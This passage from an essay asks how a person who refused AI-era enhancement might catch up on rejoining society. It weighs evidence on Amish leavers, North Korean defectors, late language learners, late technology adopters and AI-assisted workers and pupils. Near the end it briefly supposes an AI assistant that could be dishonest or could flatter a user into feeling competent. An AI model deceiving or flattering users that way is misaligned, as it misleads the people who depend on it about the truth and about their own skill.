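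Someone who leaves the Amish usually lacks a high school education, because Amish children normally finish school after the eighth grade, at about 14. In the late 1960s, Wisconsin required attendance until 16 and fined three fathers $5 each for keeping their children out of high school. The Supreme Court sided with the fathers in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), ruling that the law violated their freedom of religion. It thought that another year or two of school would do little for children preparing for Amish life and could endanger the community.

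The Court also considered children who might leave the community. It saw no evidence that Amish reliability and hard work "would fail to find ready markets in today's society". That was reasonable in 1972, when a good carpenter with an eighth-grade education could support a family, but it would not reassure people entering an economy where machines do the carpentry.

Justice William O. Douglas dissented in part. Only one of the three children, Frieda Yoder, had testified that high school was against her own beliefs, so he accepted the ruling for her father but not for the other two fathers. He wrote that a child might want to be "a pianist or an astronaut or an oceanographer", and thought a court should find out what the child wanted before letting parents rule it out. The majority answered that the state had prosecuted the parents, so the children's wishes were not at issue. Even the hearing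 Douglas wanted would help only a child who knew such careers existed, and Joan's son, living behind a firewall, might not.

Missing identity documents are a more mundane obstacle. Someone who leaves may have no birth certificate because she was born at home, or her parents may refuse to hand it over. Some Amish also have no Social Security number. Without these, she will struggle to get a driving licence, a bank account or a legal job. Anyone over 12 who applies for a first number has to attend an interview and prove who she is, which is hard for a person who has never had photo identification. Rejoining Social Security is easier for her than it was for the ministers, who had to wait for Congress, because the religious exemption that Amish people can claim ends when they leave the faith.

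What a person loses by leaving also depends on the community she leaves. Amish America's *5 Reasons Why People Leave the Amish* distinguishes people who never join the church from those who leave after baptism, which comes in early adulthood and is a lifelong promise. A person who breaks that promise can face excommunication and shunning, in which members, including her own family, restrict their dealings with her. Someone who leaves before baptism usually keeps closer ties with her family. If Joan's village had a similar rule, her son could leave at 25, before making the promise, and still come home for dinner, but Joan might not be allowed to if she left.

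Researchers usually estimate that at least 85 per cent of children raised Amish join the church, and stricter groups tend to keep more of their children than permissive ones. Wang (2015) offers an economic explanation of the Amish ban on high school. In Wang's model, each member's religious activity benefits the others, and people left to themselves would do too little of it. The ban corrects for this, likely in part by making outside careers harder to enter. If so, some of those who stay would have left if they had a diploma, and the retention rate reflects the ban as well as members' preferences. That makes the rate weaker evidence for defenders of separate communities, who can cite it as proof that members are content because they know how to leave and still stay.

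Even a community that keeps most of its children sends a steady flow of people into the wider society. If 85 per cent of each generation stay, and someone picks one child at random from each of five successive generations of a family, the chance that all five stayed is about 44 per cent. If each couple has six children, about five stay, so the community grows to about two and a half times its size each generation, and the number who leave grows with it. A society that expected such a community to shrink, and stopped admitting people from it after fifty years, could be turning away more people each year than it had admitted in any earlier year.

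Nobody has good figures on how people who leave the Amish fare, because there is no list of former Amish from which to draw a random sample. In 2006, Paul Nisley published a survey of formerly Amish professionals. According to a summary on Peaceful Societies, a website on nonviolent communities, many of them were quite positive about their Amish heritage but would not go back to it. The survey shows that people can go from an eighth-grade education to a career that needs a degree, but not how often they do, because Nisley surveyed only professionals.

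Other studies examine how and why people leave. *You Can't Change What You Were* (Foster, 2016) questions the image, common in memoirs and documentaries, of someone who flees at night with only the clothes she is wearing. *Gendered Motivations for Religious Exit among the Former Amish* (Faulkner, 2018) finds that men and women tend to leave for different reasons. An entry programme designed around one typical leaver would therefore suit many leavers badly. None of this research measures how long leavers take to catch up with people who grew up outside.

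### North Koreans in South Korea

South Korea has measured that gap every year since 2011 among North Koreans who settled there, a group that receives far more help. About 34,600 had arrived by June 2026. South Korea's constitution claims the whole peninsula, so the government already regards them as citizens. Most were born after the border closed and grew up with very restricted news of the South, which makes them the closest modern case to people leaving a firewalled region.

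VOA's *탈북민, 한국 입국부터 정착까지…조사·하나원 교육 거쳐 새 출발* describes what happens when North Korean defectors arrive in South Korea. Intelligence officers and police first question them about who they are and why they came, and not everyone qualifies for protection. Those who do spend 12 weeks at Hanawon, a residential centre that opened in 1999. There they learn about South Korean law and daily life, practise using computers, try out trades such as baking and hairdressing, and get medical and psychological care.

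A single person then receives 15 million won, about $10,400, and another 16 million towards the deposit on a rented flat. The cash is a little under six months' pay for the average North Korean worker in the South. Depending on their circumstances, people can also get living costs and medical care for the first five years, free university tuition, and up to 21 million won in bonuses for staying in a job. The Ministry of Unification's *Settlement Support for North Korean Defectors* also lists one or two volunteers to help each household settle, and special access to the national pension for people who arrive in their fifties, which Joan, at 60, would just miss.

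The Korea Hana Foundation, the public body that supports North Korean arrivals in South Korea, interviewed 2,500 of them for its 2025 survey. All were aged 15 or over and had arrived between January 1997 and December 2024. The table combines results from SBS's *올해 탈북민 고용·실업률 지표 개선…생활 만족도 최고치* (2025), OhmyNews' *북향민이 한국에서 겪는 가장 큰 어려움은?* and King's *North Korean Refugees Are Increasingly Finding Success in South Korea*. King does not name the survey that produced the figure for suicidal thoughts.

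| Measure | North Korean arrivals | Compared with the general population |
|---|---|---|
| In work or looking for it | 64.8 per cent | 0.8 points lower |
| In work | 61.3 per cent | 2.5 points lower |
| Unemployed | 5.4 per cent | 2.6 points higher |
| Workers in unskilled manual jobs | 22.3 per cent | 8.3 points higher |
| Average monthly pay | 2.61 million won | About 18 per cent lower |
| Suicidal thoughts | About 15 per cent | About three times as common |

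On King's figures, the arrivals earn 18 per cent less than South Koreans. The 23 per cent he gives as the pay gap is how much more South Koreans earn than the arrivals.

North Koreans who have moved to the South are now almost as likely to have a job as the general population, but the share in professional jobs is 11 percentage points lower. About four in ten have temporary or other irregular jobs, and most of those have contracts shorter than a year. North Korean qualifications often count for little in the South, and people who earned them have no former classmates there to recommend them.

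According to OhmyNews, more than 95 per cent of the North Koreans living in the South have been there for at least five years, so these averages mostly describe settled residents. The gaps in pay and job quality therefore can't be explained only by the difficulties of people who have just left Hanawon. But an average can't show how quickly any one person's pay rises, and the published results by length of stay cover matters other than pay. Among parents of children under 18, 65 per cent of those who had arrived within the past three years were raising them alone, compared with 35 per cent of all such parents. Moon (2025), in *2025년 북한이탈주민 월평균임금 261.4만원…81.2% “남한 생활 만족한다”*, reports that satisfaction with life in the South was highest among people who had been there for three to five years, at 83.2 per cent compared with an average of 81.2 per cent. Satisfaction therefore does not simply keep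 rising with time.

Some trends for the whole group look encouraging. The employment gap narrowed by 0.9 points in a year, and 14 per cent reported discrimination or contempt in the past year, the lowest figure so far. In Segye Ilbo's *이주태 남북하나재단 이사장 직무대행 “탈북민 정책, 생애주기별 맞춤지원 필요”*, the foundation's acting head, Lee Ju-tae, says the share receiving welfare for living costs has fallen from over 40 per cent in the foundation's early days to 22.9 per cent, and he credits the support system. Part of the fall may also be due to fewer arrivals, since newcomers are the most likely to need that welfare and arrivals dropped from 2,914 in 2009 to 223 in 2025.

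Lee thinks the harder problem begins after people have settled in. Many still have trouble forming relationships, and hide where they come from because they expect to be unwelcome if they mention it. Segye Ilbo reported in *한국 출생 자녀도 장학금 대상…하나재단, 북향민 정착 지원 확대* that the foundation also decided in 2026 to offer scholarships to arrivals' children born in South Korea. Officials evidently think some of these children still need help, even though they have never lived anywhere else.

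### Which gaps closed, and for whom

Time helped newcomers most when they lacked something specific that they could acquire. Survivors of epidemics gained immunity, a former Amish teenager can get her papers within months and a diploma within a few years, and North Koreans in South Korea have found jobs at almost the normal rate. Newcomers have been slower to catch up in pay, professional work and friendship, because these depend on decades of experience and acquaintance that locals already have. If Joan returned to a society like present-day South Korea, she could expect to have a job and a flat long before she had anyone to call in an emergency.

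None of the host societies had a superintelligent helper. One could have nursed the Yora continuously for fifty years, or spent every evening teaching a former baker from Hamhung to become an accountant. It could also keep someone company if she had no friends nearby, though it is uncertain whether that would lead her to other people or replace them.

None of these groups joined people with enhanced minds, and this counts heavily against Joan. An Amish leaver who studies for ten years is learning things that people with brains like hers invented and teach. North Koreans who move to the South share its language and much of its history, but still earn 18 per cent less than South Koreans. Their case shows how much of a gap can remain even when two populations have the same abilities and the host spends generously on closing it. A much smaller gap for an unenhanced Joan would therefore be surprising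 unless the AI's help were far better than Hanawon's. Researchers have measured more directly, in people who learned late, how much of the difference good teaching can make up and whether being 60 makes it harder.

The North Koreans who reach the South are also unrepresentative of their country. About 72 per cent are women. OhmyNews' *같은 북한에서 왔다고 다 같은 생각을 하는 것은 아니다* reports that 85 per cent come from three north-eastern provinces, and that 84 per cent had been labourers, dependants or out of work. Only about 2 per cent had been professionals. Their background probably makes the pay gap wider than it would be for an average North Korean. But people who have survived an illegal journey through China are likely to be unusually determined, and many recent arrivals had spent years in China getting used to a market economy. Nobody knows which effect is larger. People who leave the Amish also differ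 from those who stay, at least in having wanted to leave.

This matters less for predicting how Joan will do, since she too would have chosen to come, but it matters a great deal if her whole region returns after a vote. The newcomers would then include neighbours who had voted against returning, and some who were too old or ill to have come alone. The Amazon is the only one of the three cases in which whole communities entered together, willing or not, and the survivors there needed care for years.

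## Measurements of late learners and late adopters

A North Korean in Seoul who earns less than her neighbours arrived late, but she also arrived without recognised qualifications, savings or old classmates, so nobody can tell from her pay how much of the gap comes from lateness alone. Some researchers have come closer to isolating the effect of lateness by measuring people or countries that differ mainly in when they started.

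### Starting a language late

Adults who move abroad usually learn the local language well enough to work and make friends, but most keep making small mistakes that people who arrived as children don't. Hartshorne, Tenenbaum and Pinker (2018), in *A critical period for second language acquisition*, wanted to find the age at which the ability to learn grammar declines. They needed far more people than a laboratory could test, so they put a short English quiz online that guessed each player's native language and dialect. It spread on social media and gave them usable results from 669,498 people.

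How good someone finally gets at a language is different from how fast they learn at a given age, because a slow learner may get there with enough time. The study separates the two with a simple model. A person's grasp of grammar, on a scale where 1 is complete mastery, is

1 − e^(−*L*)

where *L* is all the learning the person has done so far. Each year adds an amount to *L* that depends on the person's learning rate at that age and on how much English they meet. The model fitted the scores best when the learning rate stayed level until 17.4 years of age and then fell steadily. It then explained 89 per cent of the variation, compared with 66 per cent if the rate never changed.

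A falling learning rate can make a gap permanent. In an invented example, an adult learning at her present rate would halve her remaining gap every five years. If that rate stayed constant, a sixty-fourth of the gap would be left after thirty years. But if the rate also halved every five years, she would never close more than about 63 per cent of the gap.

People had to start learning English by about age 10 to 12 to become as good as those who had learned it alongside another language from birth. That is well before 17.4, the age at which the learning rate starts to fall, because grammar takes so long to master. Most of the learning takes 10 to 20 years, and even native speakers improve slightly until about age 30. Someone who starts at 14 gets little more than three years at the full rate.

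The lasting difference is small, though. People who started in their late twenties and lived among English speakers eventually outscored the youngest native speakers in the sample, who were about 7. Hartshorne and colleagues also cite experiments in which adults learn faster than children in the first few months, perhaps because they use deliberate strategies. If the transformed society's language were no harder than English, Joan could probably learn to hold a conversation in it, but she would still sound like a late learner.

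Other researchers dispute the sharp cut-off. Vanhove (2013), in *The Critical Period Hypothesis in Second Language Acquisition*, had already reanalysed two smaller datasets and concluded that no critical period governs how age affects second-language learning. Van der Slik, Schepens and colleagues (2021) reanalysed the large dataset in *Critical Period Claim Revisited* and argued that a single cut-off at age 17.4 for everyone is an artefact. When they fitted the groups separately, a smooth decline worked better for people who spoke only English, for bilinguals and for those who had moved to an English-speaking country early. The dispute remains unresolved, because a further analysis with 466,607 more people and better scoring again found a sharp decline beginning at the end of adolescence.

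In Science News Explores' *Your window to learn new languages may still be open*, two psycholinguists question the quiz. Elissa Newport points out that it tested nobody under 7, which makes it hard to judge how long English takes to learn. David Barner thinks it is unclear how well an online test measures people's ability to speak. But Mayberry, in *Rethinking the critical period for language*, finds no dispute that people who start learning a language later generally end up less proficient, and the pattern also holds for sign languages.

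For Joan's son, who asks to join at 25, it hardly matters whether the decline is sudden or gradual, since he is past the best age either way. The study is less useful for Joan, because its analysis of the level people finally reach includes only those with at least 30 years' experience who were no older than 70, which leaves out everyone who started after 40.

A late learner's standing also depends on whom she has to match. *Is Adult Second Language Acquisition Defective?* compares two samples of native English speakers who took the same picture test. The normal range began at a score of 83 in a sample that roughly mirrored the British population, and at 89 in a better-educated sample. A late learner who scored 85 would be within the normal range of the first sample but below that of the second. Similarly, Joan might fit in well in a society where some people had refused enhancement and others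 had accepted only a little, but badly where everybody had the latest version.

### Countries that adopt a technology late

Economists can trace late adoption by whole countries over two centuries. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2018) covers 25 technologies, from cotton spindles to the internet, in 139 countries. It found that poor countries now get new technologies almost as soon as rich ones do, but have fallen further behind in how intensively they use them.

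Both can be true because a country counts as having adopted the telephone once it has a single one. A country may get its first line only five years after its neighbour and, decades later, still have a quarter as many lines relative to the size of its economy. On a graph of telephone use over time, adopting late shifts a country's curve to the right, and using telephones sparingly lowers it. Importing the next invention sooner shifts that invention's curve to the left but doesn't raise it.

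The table gives typical values calculated from the trend lines that Comin and Mestieri fitted. Their "Western" group includes Japan, Australia and New Zealand.

| Year of invention | Lag in Western countries | Lag in other countries | Intensity of use in other countries, compared with Western ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 37 years | 79 years | 55 per cent |
| 1970 | 12 years | 16 years | 26 per cent |

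The gap between Western and other countries in when new technologies arrived shrank from 42 years to about 4, while the gap in how much they used those technologies widened. When Comin and Mestieri put both trends into a model of economic growth, the modeled income gap between the two groups grew by a factor of 2.9 between 1820 and 2000, compared with 3.9 for the actual gap.

Mobile phones are a good test because people seem able to adopt them late at no disadvantage. They reached the average country 14 years after their invention, but that country used them only about 48 per cent as intensively as Western countries did, even after allowing for income. The comparison of incomes ends in 2000, before most people in poor countries had a mobile phone, so the 48 per cent figure may have risen a great deal since.

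The researchers inferred most of these lags from the shape of each curve. They assumed that curves bend in the same way everywhere, and this assumption held up fairly well when they relaxed it. Only 65 per cent of the combinations of country and technology gave estimates that were plausible and precise enough to use. The researchers don't try to explain why use diverged, but they mention possible obstacles, such as too few roads for cars or too little credit to buy machines.

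Lateness itself probably doesn't cause light use. If it did, shorter lags should have led to heavier use, and the opposite happened. This suggests that a thirty-year delay needn't make Joan use the transformed society's tools less than her sister does. But it also means that giving her the tools on the day she arrives won't be enough if she lacks whatever makes them useful, such as work to do with them or people to contact.

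### Getting an AI assistant five months late

The closest measurement of late adopters of AI comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 agents, most of them from the Philippines, who answered small businesses' questions about software by text chat. Mainly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21, the firm gradually gave agents an assistant that suggested replies. It used GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020 that is very weak by the standards of late 2026.

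Because agents got the assistant at different times, the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting. Agents with access solved 15 per cent more problems an hour, and the least skilled fifth solved 36 per cent more. The most skilled fifth handled slightly more chats an hour, but the quality of their work fell slightly, and the number of problems they solved an hour didn't change significantly. The assistant's maker had given extra weight to the best agents' chats when training it, so the assistant probably helped mainly by passing on their habits, which would also explain why the best agents gained so little.

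Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that new customer-support agents solved about 1.8 problems an hour. Those without the AI assistant took eight to ten months to reach 2.5, while those who had it from the start took two months and passed 3 after five months. A group that got the assistant in its fifth month improved slowly before that and afterwards followed the same path as agents who had always had it, with no visible lasting effect from the delay.

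Managers chose which agents got the assistant and when, and agents who eventually received it were already performing better than those who never did. The researchers adjust for this in several ways, and a pilot that randomly assigned about 50 workers gave similar results, although data on its control group were missing. A more serious limitation is that everyone worked for one firm or its contractors, on tasks people could already do well, and the delay was five months.

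### Doing well with help and being able to do it alone

A worker who solves more problems with an assistant may have become better at the job or just be copying its suggestions. Assisted performance is how well someone does with the assistant, and own ability is how well they do once it is removed. A test taken with the assistant on measures only assisted performance.

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. In autumn 2023, pupils practised mathematics with their notes alone, with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, or with a GPT-4 tutor that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers. All then sat an exam without AI. Compared with using notes alone, the chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent but lowered exam scores by 17 per cent. The tutor raised practice scores by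 127 per cent and left exam scores about the same.

Pupils who used the plain chatbot didn't realise that they had learned less. The experiment covered one school and a few lessons. GPT-4 also often got the problems wrong, so a current model might do better or might make copying even more tempting.

Technical failures sometimes cut the support agents off from the assistant for minutes or hours. During these outages, they still finished chats faster than they had before getting the assistant.

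| Group | With the AI | Without it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils with a plain chatbot | 48 per cent higher practice scores | 17 per cent lower exam scores |
| Pupils with a tutor that gave hints | 127 per cent higher practice scores | About the same exam scores |
| Support agents | Chats 10 to 15 per cent shorter | Chats 15 to 25 per cent shorter |

The outage estimates are imprecise because outages were rare, and customers may have asked different questions during them, so the figures don't show that agents worked better without the assistant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put more weight on the change over time. During outages one month after getting the assistant, agents were hardly faster than before they had it, but after three months they were clearly faster. Agents who had often followed its suggestions improved, while those who had mostly ignored them did not.

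This is nearly the opposite of what happened to the pupils who copied, probably because the agents saw whether each suggestion worked. An agent who sends a suggested question can see the customer calm down and will remember to ask it next time, while a pupil who copies an answer learns nothing about how to reach it.

How much skill of her own Joan needs depends on what she wants to do. If an assistant is always available, she could shop, travel and perhaps do a job without learning much. But she would need her own skills to judge whether the assistant is honest, because she couldn't rely on its own answer. An assistant that made her feel competent could also hide how little she had learned, as the chatbot did with the pupils. A good entry programme would therefore sometimes test her without the assistant.

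### Whether long-time AI users stay ahead

In the March edition of its *Economic Index* report, Anthropic (2026) compared newer and older users of Claude, its AI model, using conversations from one week in February. People who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely than newer users to have a successful conversation. The difference was about 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrow kind of task, and about 4 after it also allowed for country, the version of Claude and the purpose of the conversation.

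The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* concludes that getting good results is a skill that improves with practice. The figures don't establish this, though it may be right. People who signed up early may have been more technical to begin with, and those who got poor results may have quit, leaving only successful users in the older group. Claude also judged which conversations had succeeded. Anthropic mentions the problems with who signed up and who stayed, and says it hopes to separate them from learning over time.

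Joan would want to know whether people who started in February 2026 had caught up by August, but the March report doesn't follow the same newcomers for months. A lead of 3 to 5 points also doesn't show how much starting late matters. If newcomers gain it in their first six months, starting late puts them half a year behind, but if it reflects differences between the people in the two groups, waiting makes no difference to them.

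The same report also has figures for places. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of American usage from the five states that used Claude most per person fell from 30 to 24 per cent. Among countries, the share of the top 20 rose from 45 to 48 per cent. Latecomers were catching up within the United States but not between countries, which fits the divergence in use that Comin and Mestieri found in older technologies. Anthropic expects use per person to even out across the states in five to nine years at the current rate, compared with its earlier estimate of two to five.

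*Anthropic's Economic Index June 2026 report (2026)* surveyed about 9,700 users. Those who delegate the most work to Claude tend to feel that their skills are becoming more valuable. They may be right about the job market, but given the results of the Turkish experiment, feeling more skilled is poor evidence that someone could do the work alone.

### How many refusers change their minds

All these people wanted to learn the language or use the tool, or at least had an employer who wanted them to, whereas Joan at first refused. KFF, an American health research organisation, measured how well an early refusal predicts a later one. In January 2021, when few people could yet get a COVID-19 vaccine, it asked American adults whether they planned to get one, and it surveyed the same people again in June.

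Ninety-two per cent of those who had wanted the vaccine as soon as possible had received it, compared with 54 per cent of those who had said they would wait and see. Among people who had said they would definitely refuse, or would get it only if required, 24 per cent had been vaccinated.

Refusal was therefore a good but far from perfect guide to what people would do. The 24 per cent overstates how many changed their minds, because people who had said "only if required" and whose employers then required it had done what they said. The answers were also self-reported and covered only six months. Nobody can project the figure over Joan's thirty years, since those who still refused in June were probably the firmest.

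Many who changed their minds said they had seen friends and relatives take the vaccine without harm, or had talked to family members or a doctor. This bears on Amodei's fear that people who refuse AI will keep refusing, which he illustrated with the anti-vaccine movement. Refusers can correct a mistake if they live among people who accepted, but a firewall would remove the evidence that changed these people's minds. Vaccination was also free and quick, and it was a familiar kind of procedure. Someone deciding whether to accept a new mind could learn much less from watching a neighbour.

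### Where the measurements and the histories disagree

Catching up looks much easier in the data on support agents than in the data on North Koreans. Agents who got the assistant five months late were soon on the same path as everyone else, while the North Koreans still earn less than South Koreans years after arriving. The agents lacked one tool in a job they already had, and they were measured by how many problems they solved per hour. The North Koreans were measured by pay, which depends much more on contacts and on what employers think of a person's past. If they were measured only by problems solved per hour, there might be no gap at all.

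Grammar doesn't explain the histories either. Amish children normally learn English and North Koreans speak Korean, yet both groups still face obstacles when they join the neighboring society. If Joan also had to learn a new language, she would have that disadvantage in addition to theirs.

Sparrow's argument about obsolescence predicts that people with early enhancements will fall behind those who get later ones. The AI studies did not find this pattern. Agents who joined later, and so may have started with a newer version of the assistant, gained about as much in their first month as earlier ones had, and Anthropic's long-standing customers do better than its new ones. But a company can update software for everybody at once, and Sparrow was worried about enhancements that nobody can replace. Grammar is a closer comparison, because children build it into their brains over many years. People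 who start learning it late are at a disadvantage, which supports his suggestion that some implants might work well only in the young.

Joan could catch up quickly if enhancement is like software, but she might never do so if it is like grammar. These studies can't show which it is, because everyone in them had an ordinary human brain and was learning something that other ordinary people had already mastered. English grammar also barely changes while people learn it, so even a slow learner gets closer to it every year. The assistant brought weak agents nearer to the best ones but did almost nothing for the best, who had no better human agents to copy. An unenhanced Joan would be trying to reach a level that no one in these studies had reached, among people who kept changing while she studied.
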